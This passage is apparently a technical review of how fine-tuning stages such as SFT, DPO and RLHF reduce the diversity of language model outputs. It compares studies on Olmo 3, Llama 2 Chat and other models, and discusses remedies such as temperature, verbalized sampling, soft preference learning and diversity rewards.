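DPO comes from rearranging the formula for the RLHF optimum. At that optimum, a response's reward equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a constant. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

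loss = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared.

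Peeperkorn and colleagues used 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with at least 50 human-written stories, and had the models write 50 stories per prompt. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, and the last training stage had little effect. DPO reduced recall, which measures how many of the human stories resemble something the model writes, much more than SFT did.

Each sample began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models otherwise often failed to write a story at all. Some of the measured variety therefore came from these human-written openings. Fine-tuned models also wrote less varied stories when the prompt was formatted as a chat message than when it was formatted as text to continue, so part of the difference between a base model and a chat model comes from how people prompt them.

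### Olmo 3: three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* has the most detailed breakdown by stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a later model in the same family with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included the Reddit summaries. All the checkpoints descend from one base model by three routes:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty.
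- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, with about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT, and about 260,000 DPO pairs.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its six variants went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

The researchers removed Think's reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed embedding distance between responses to the same prompt, in percentage points of the base model's score.

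| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Reddit summaries | −53 | −2 | +1 | −24 | −19 | +1 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested topics | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| School maths | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

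Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow, keeping 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, but nearly all of Think's loss happened during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model narrows more than how narrow it ends up. They attribute Think's early loss to its examples coming from only two sources.

The comparison is seriously confounded because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not the base model. Instruct's 38% loss of diversity is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first cut diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. On Reddit summaries, embedding distance fell from 0.353 to 0.168, then rose to 0.268.

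This recovery supports Skobelev and colleagues' finding that SFT can widen a narrow model. But it does not show how much variety the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data. Besides changing the number of sources, the second round also removed the reasoning and added new kinds of task.

DPO's larger effect on Instruct is also hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little variety left to lose. That explains part of the difference, but DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety in Instruct (more than a third) than in Think (about a tenth). The DPO data differed too, because Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

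The Reddit results are especially relevant to the 2020 models. After SFT, an automated judge preferred Instruct's summaries to the reference summaries 72% of the time. DPO then removed another 19 points of diversity without improving the preference rate, which slipped to 70%. On CNN/DailyMail articles, DPO removed 53 points of diversity but raised the preference rate from 20% to 95%.

The base model's Reddit score may include unwanted variety. Outputs on this task averaged 283 words across the 13 checkpoints, whereas OpenAI limited its summaries to 48 tokens, so some models probably kept writing after they had finished the summary.

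RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even without a KL penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* argues that reinforcement learning without this penalty inevitably leads to collapse, but evidently that need not happen within a practical amount of training. However, training changed most RL-Zero variants little in other ways too, which may be the main reason they kept their variety. On school maths, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

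**Does written reasoning cause the narrowing?** Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Summaries became more varied, but most other tasks changed little. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it more than doubled on CNN/DailyMail. Much of the regained variety may have been bad summaries, because quality dropped sharply at the same time, and the preference rate on Reddit fell from 38% to 13%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and not in the format, because they report that removing the reasoning restored no diversity on any task. Their summary scores contradict that report.

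### How much of the loss was errors?

Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much on six tasks where a program can check each response. They compared the embedding distance among all 16 responses with the distance among only the correct ones. If diversity falls by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among correct responses, roughly 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct responses. The last column below shows this percentage, calculated from their scores for the base model and the final Instruct model.

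| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Narrowing among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
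| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives broadly similar figures for five of the tasks, but puts MBPP at 38%, which does not fit the paper's own scores. By those scores, most of the lost variety was among correct responses on every task except HumanEval, where the base model's programs were very varied mainly because most of them failed. A separate comparison of program structure found the same pattern, with correct HumanEval solutions as varied after training as before and correct MBPP solutions more alike.

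The method probably understates the narrowing on hard tasks. A prompt counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. For a weak base model, that leaves mostly easy problems, which may have fewer different solutions. The trained model's score also covers harder problems, so the two scores are based on different sets of problems.

None of the six tasks involves summaries or stories. The instruction task is the closest to InstructGPT's prompts, but its checks cover only explicit requirements, such as a word limit, so a response counted as correct can still be poor.

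### What Olmo 3 can say about PPO on human preferences

Olmo 3's training differs from InstructGPT's at every stage:

| | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | About 13,000, from contractors | About 2.2 million, largely from other models, after 2.3 million for Think |
| Preference data | Rankings by human labellers | About 260,000 pairs, some judged by GPT models |
| Preference training | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
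| Reward in the RL stage | Reward model's score | Automatic checks |
| KL penalty in the RL stage | Yes, β = 0.02 | None |

The two final stages are both called reinforcement learning, but they reward responses differently. A learned reward model gives almost every response a different score, so optimisation can favour one good story over another. A check for a correct answer gives all correct answers the same reward, so the reward does not favour one over another. The small average effect of Olmo 3's RL stage therefore does not suggest that PPO against a reward model would also have a small effect.

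DPO is the closer analogue to RLHF, because it also learns from preferences and has the same theoretical optimum. Its effect on Instruct makes it more plausible that PPO on preferences narrows outputs too. But the two methods can behave very differently in practice. In Karouzos and colleagues' other study, PPO and DPO produced about equally varied news summaries after training on Reddit data, but PPO's summaries were far more varied than DPO's after training on synthetic data.

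### Why the studies blame different stages

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Kirk and colleagues compared diversity between SFT and RLHF, so they could not detect any diversity that SFT had already removed. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared models before and after SFT, which leaves out the effect of preference training. Skobelev and colleagues used human responses as the standard, so a model that loses variety may be getting closer to it.

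The order of training also matters because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a narrow SFT dataset makes later stages look harmless. If Think were the only Olmo 3 model, SFT would seem responsible for almost all of the narrowing, but the Instruct results on CNN/DailyMail summaries would point to DPO.

Whether variety fell at all can depend on the measure. On Reddit summaries, EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.37 for the base model to 0.68 for Olmo 3 Instruct, while embedding distance, which measures variety in content, fell from 0.353 to 0.207. Someone who measured only wording would conclude that fine-tuning had made the summaries more diverse.

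The evidence conflicts most clearly on stories. Peeperkorn and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both used Reddit story prompts and models from the same developer, but Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the narrowing to DPO, while Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 49 points of Olmo 3 Instruct's diversity and DPO only 9. The SFT data had changed between the model generations, and Olmo 3 Instruct had already gone through Think's SFT. The first study also started each story with a different human opening and measured diversity partly by recall, while the second used one fixed prompt and embedding distance. Either the training or the measurements could explain the conflicting results.

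These differences make Olmo 3's percentages a poor guide to OpenAI's models. The 2020 summarisation models had one epoch of SFT on summaries by many Reddit users. These conditions are close to those in which SFT should preserve human variety, so PPO is more likely to be the main cause of narrowing in these models. InstructGPT's demonstrations came from about 40 people following shared instructions, so SFT could have contributed more to its narrowing, even though PPO started from models with only two epochs of SFT.

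## Is the lost variety useful, and can it be recovered?

Some of the variety that fine-tuning removes is just poor text, and one long answer can include viewpoints that a base model would spread over several answers. But fine-tuning also removes good alternatives, and strongly one-sided training can leave a model unable to take the other side even when asked. Different prompts and training objectives restore much of the variety, so models can often still produce responses they now rarely give.

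### Several viewpoints in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that fine-tuning mostly discards bad answers and merges good ones. They compared the base model Llama 2 7B with its fine-tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. Each model gave five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial subjects and 50 open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better.

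Repeated answers did become more alike. The researchers measured overlap as the number of different word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. On the controversial questions, overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's rating of helpfulness rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. Length probably explains some of the extra overlap, because two long answers on one subject share many common words. But length cannot be the only cause of high overlap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and had an overlap of 0.45.

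Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully the chat model's answer covered the information in each base-model answer. When coverage was poor, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. In one case it was a block of machine-readable data.

GPT-4 also classified the answers to controversial questions as yes, no, both or something else. Most of the base model's answers were yes or no. Llama 2 Chat presented both sides much more often, and its stance varied less between samples. In Lake and colleagues' terms, it had lost distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, and gained Overton pluralism, where a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views.

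This seems a good trade for a question with two well-known sides, but it is less convincing for other tasks. Llama 2 Chat had eleven times as many words to work with, whereas OpenAI limited its Reddit summaries to 48 tokens. Five different stories about a bear cannot be merged into one without losing most of what made them different. Lake and colleagues left summarisation, OpenAI's original task, out of their open-ended set, along with rewriting and coding, so their study does not cover it. GPT-4's ratings also determined which answers counted as helpful, so losing an unusual but worthwhile answer would not count as a loss if its rating was low.

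### Counting only acceptable responses

Shypula and colleagues used their count of different acceptable responses on both programs and stories. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe a function's input but not what the function should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was acceptable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two acceptable programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any test input.

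Models trained on preferences produced more duplicates among their working programs than SFT models, by 1.3 standard deviations. But they wrote so many more working programs that they still scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on the combined measure. The increase in duplicates agrees with the Olmo 3 tests, in which most of the variety lost on five of six checkable tasks was among correct answers.

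The better model can therefore depend on how many samples a user draws. Suppose model A's programs work half the time and are spread evenly over 100 kinds, while model B's always work but come in only 20 kinds. In 32 tries, A gives about 15 different working programs and B about 16. In 200 tries, A gives about 63 and B gives 20. Broken programs are easy to detect and discard, so someone who can draw 200 samples should prefer A. The test is also easy to pass, since a program can run without errors and still do nothing useful.

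For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each story's quality and the similarity of pairs, both from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings, multiplied by 1 minus the similarity. The paper again reports a large gain from preference training over SFT, but its raw scores do not show one. Across four model families or sizes and three prompt styles, SFT models and the DPO models trained from them both average 16.9 out of 100, while base models average 9.1.

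The scores for Tulu 3 70B, an openly documented fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, show why. These come from the simplest prompt, with no worked examples:

| Training | Quality | Difference between stories | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68 | 57 | 22.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 90 | 25 | 17.9 |
| SFT, DPO and PPO | 92 | 21 | 16.0 |

Here, better writing did not make up for the stories being more alike. With the other two prompts, the final model scored slightly higher than the SFT model. Compared with a base model, fine-tuning as a whole clearly gives a user more stories that are both good and different from each other, but the preference stage's gain in quality seems roughly equal to its loss of variety.

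### Losing the ability to take the other side

A fixed default matters less if a user can ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether that remains possible. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

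The researchers trained models to favour one end of one value, with a separate run for each of the twelve ends. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They then gave the models new questions, including some on work and family, two subjects kept out of training. Some prompts gave no further guidance, while others specified which value to follow.

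Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first epoch. As training continued, they became worse at choosing the other side when told to. In the SFT runs on Llama-3.1, the share of questions on which the model followed both instructions fell to nearly zero. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at choosing the other side when told to.

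In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues could calculate the average reward and the KL penalty exactly, without sampling responses, because each question had only two answers. Chance differences in which responses the policy sampled therefore cannot explain the loss, and optimising strongly for one side was enough to cause it.

The researchers tested whether the model was refusing the instruction or could no longer tell which answer the instruction called for. They showed it a question and a description of one value, and asked which answer matched. Performance on this task often fell at about the same rate as the ability to follow instructions. On most questions where the model failed to follow an instruction, it also failed to recognise the right answer, though on a smaller number it recognised the answer and still did not give it.

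Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both recognition and instruction following rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The researchers caution that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between near-identical tasks. Even so, the quick recovery on new questions suggests that the models still had most of the relevant knowledge but had stopped using it.

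This is good evidence that one-sided training can do more than set a default, but the training was much more one-sided than ordinary preference data. OpenAI's labellers compared responses to a wide mix of prompts, so InstructGPT was probably pushed far less towards any one value. The training also affected what models could write freely less than which options they chose. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training.

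### Raising the temperature

If fine-tuning only sharpened the output distribution, flattening it should recover the lost responses. Raising the sampling temperature flattens it one token at a time, which works reasonably well when good alternatives still have a few per cent of the probability.

Instruction-tuned models often give alternative answers very little probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 tries. On some of their tests, the log-probabilities of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 tries.

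A second problem is that temperature affects every token alike, whether or not there is a real choice to make. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved correctly at temperature 0 and tested what happened when the model picked a different number partway through. In a problem about sports gear, the model should have written 20 as the price of the cleats. When it picked 30 instead, it continued with "30 - 20 = 10" and gave a final answer of 105 instead of 115. A similar error can occur in a summary wherever it states a fact from the post.

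Such mistakes add up over a long response. If a higher temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, only 13% of 200-token responses will have none. Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict where an unlikely token would spoil the answer, and used temperature 0 only at those points. This gave a better balance of accuracy and variety on three sets of maths problems. But the classifier learned from problems with answers that a computer can check, and stories have no such answers.

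Raising the temperature fails to recover the lost responses because fine-tuning changes some token choices much more than others, and no single temperature can reverse these uneven changes. The model may still be able to produce those responses.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias in human ratings, also proposed a remedy that needs no training. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five responses in one reply, each with an estimated probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for a distribution of jokes, it contains several.

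Across poems, stories and jokes, asking for several responses with their probabilities made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and human raters' scores rose by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more. Users can also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 10%, and lower thresholds gave more variety. The main drawback is that quality falls when one reply contains too many responses, so the researchers split large batches across several requests.

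These results show that fine-tuned models can still write the missing alternatives, but they are weaker evidence about the distribution of single responses. A model writing a list has its earlier items in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate samples. Five jokes in a list should therefore differ more than five jokes sampled separately, even if fine-tuning had not narrowed the model's outputs.

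Asking for probabilities may also matter less than asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues found that a list with probabilities gave more variety than a plain list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little difference. On a set of simple questions with many correct answers, Llama 8B covered 92% of the answers within 100 attempts when asked for all possible answers, and 94% when also asked for probabilities. GPT-4o covered 93% with the plain request and 87% with probabilities.

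**Describing and sampling.** Jang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can describe a distribution and whether it can sample from one. They gave GPT-4o target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and compared its answers with the targets. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. When GPT-4o gave one answer per request, the average error was at least 0.43 for every prompt wording. When it described the whole distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or as probabilities, the error was 0.03.

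The prompt behind the second figure already contained the target, so the model could repeat it. A test on opinion surveys is more informative. GPT-4o answered 100 Pew questions in the role of 100 different people, and the error against the real results was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked it once per question for the public's distribution of answers, the error was 0.22. The model may have seen Pew's published results in training, but it evidently had information about the spread of opinion that its single answers did not reflect.

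In a related test, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 52% of the time. It still favoured a single number, but a different one, which supports the idea that outputs collapse to different responses under different prompts.

This failure is not specific to RLHF. In OLMo-2, the error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after the final reinforcement learning stage. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its fine-tuning as supervised only. More training on ordinary text did not raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

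### Giving entropy its own weight

If the RLHF objective causes the narrowing, changing the objective should reduce it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that standard RLHF gives the two terms of the KL penalty, entropy and probability under the reference model, the same weight, β. Their method, soft preference learning, gives entropy a separate weight, which they write as α (unrelated to the α in the formula for typicality bias):

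J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

Combining the terms, as in the derivation for standard RLHF, gives:

J(π) = −α Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α))]

The best policy is therefore proportional to the expression in the inner brackets:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

With α = β, this is the usual optimum. With a larger α, it is the usual optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β works like a temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. It keeps the responses in the same order of probability, so the most likely response stays the same. Applying a temperature to each token can change that order.

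The table shows the optimum for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with β at 0.1, the value used in the experiments.

| Labellers' preference | α/β = 1 (standard) | α/β = 2 | α/β = 5 | α/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 88/12 | 73/27 | 60/40 | 55/45 |
| 60/40 | 98/2 | 88/12 | 69/31 | 60/40 |
| 80/20 | 99.9999/0.0001 | 99.9/0.1 | 94/6 | 80/20 |

In the last column, α is 1 and the policy reproduces the labellers' split, as in preference matching. Doubling the entropy weight helps a good deal when preferences are close but hardly at all when they are lopsided.

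The formula also shows where quality suffers. At α/β = 10, it raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1, so a response a trillion times less probable than another counts as only 16 times less probable. Most responses that improbable are nonsense, and there are vastly more of them than sensible ones.

For their experiments, Slocum and colleagues turned the objective into a version of DPO:

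loss = −E[log σ(α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

This loss compares only the responses in the preference data, so it never directly pushes the policy to spread probability over nonsense. That may be why the method avoided the unreadable text that Xiao and colleagues got when they added a full entropy bonus to RLHF.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preference data and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They tried values of α/β from 1 to 11 and compared the results with ordinary DPO at higher temperatures. Soft preference learning gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. When the comparison included sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens, it gave the best trade-off in six of the nine.

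One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. Both printed DPO stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. At temperature 1.4, one DPO story turns into symbols and fragments of code. With α/β at 2, the doctors have different names and the relatives are a mother and a sister, but one story mentions a Brenden without making clear who that is. Quality kept falling as α rose, but even the highest values never produced mostly nonsense.

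A test on maths problems measured how variety affects results when someone wants only one answer. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. On the hardest school-maths problems, where the model had up to 128 tries, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Soft preference learning needed 84 tries to match ordinary DPO's result with 128. These hard problems were only some of the 200 in the sample, so the exact margins are uncertain.

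The results support the view that the standard objective removes variety that a different objective would keep. They also give a reason to keep some of the sharpening. Raters in the preference data disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably error, so a policy that reproduced it would give worse answers more often.

### Rewarding responses for being different

Adding entropy rewards any kind of spread, including synonyms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward differences in meaning. Their method, Darling, samples eight responses to a prompt and uses a classifier, trained on human judgements, to decide which of them say essentially the same thing. Each response then earns:

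reward = quality × share of the other responses that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality of 0.9, and two of them play on the same double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and get 0.9. The average reward is 0.75, so training makes the two "bug" jokes less likely and the other two more likely. If the reward were quality alone, all four would get the same reward and training would not change how likely they are.

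The reward for a kind of response falls as that kind becomes more common, which counteracts collapse. Suppose there are two kinds, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the better one has a share p. If one ignores the KL penalty, the shares settle where 0.9 × (1 − p) equals 0.6 × p, so p is 60%. Training on quality alone would push p towards 100%. But if the weaker kind had a quality of only 0.1, it would still make up 10% of the responses, so the method could in principle keep bad responses because they are rare.

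In practice, quality went up when Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts. The table shows the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, which tests for repeated answers, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares answers.

| | 8B: distinct responses | 8B: win rate | 70B: distinct responses | 70B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
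| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

On the 8B model, ordinary GRPO against a learned reward model removed more than half of the distinct responses, a much larger loss than GX-Chen and colleagues saw in a similar test on a smaller model. The loss barely showed in the share of distinct four-word phrases, which fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Darling avoided the loss and still won more comparisons, so GRPO's gain in quality did not depend on losing variety. Li and colleagues suggest that varied samples help the policy find better responses during training. Part of Darling's advantage could also come from dropping a rescaling step that the GRPO baseline kept.

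Win rates can miss some drawbacks. In one NoveltyBench prompt, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, the model named three different shops in four answers, but justified each choice at length. These answers were more informative but ignored the user's request to leave out the reasoning.

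*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) guards more directly against rewarding bad responses. Its method, MoDA, gives a response a bonus for being different only if the response's quality passes a threshold, which depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching to another language, which are two easy ways to look different. During training, the model receives six copies of each prompt, labelled "role 1" to "role 6", and learns to answer each one differently.

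The experiment started from Qwen3-8B. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained one gave 40. Embedding distance on four open-ended tasks rose by 156%, while average accuracy on seven general tests rose by about 10 percentage points. The variety appears when a user supplies the role labels. Without them, the model is meant to behave as usual, so someone who wants one good answer should not get a worse one because of the training.

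Dierking and colleagues propose a third kind of objective, in which developers decide how often each viewpoint should appear and training penalises departures from that mix. In theory, this changes only the balance between viewpoints and leaves the relative probabilities of responses that express the same viewpoint as they were under RLHF. In two small tests on Llama 3 8B, the mix of views on one value moved closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another value. To reduce sampling, however, the practical version measures the mix across many prompts rather than for each prompt separately. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, while still giving the same answer every time a question was repeated.
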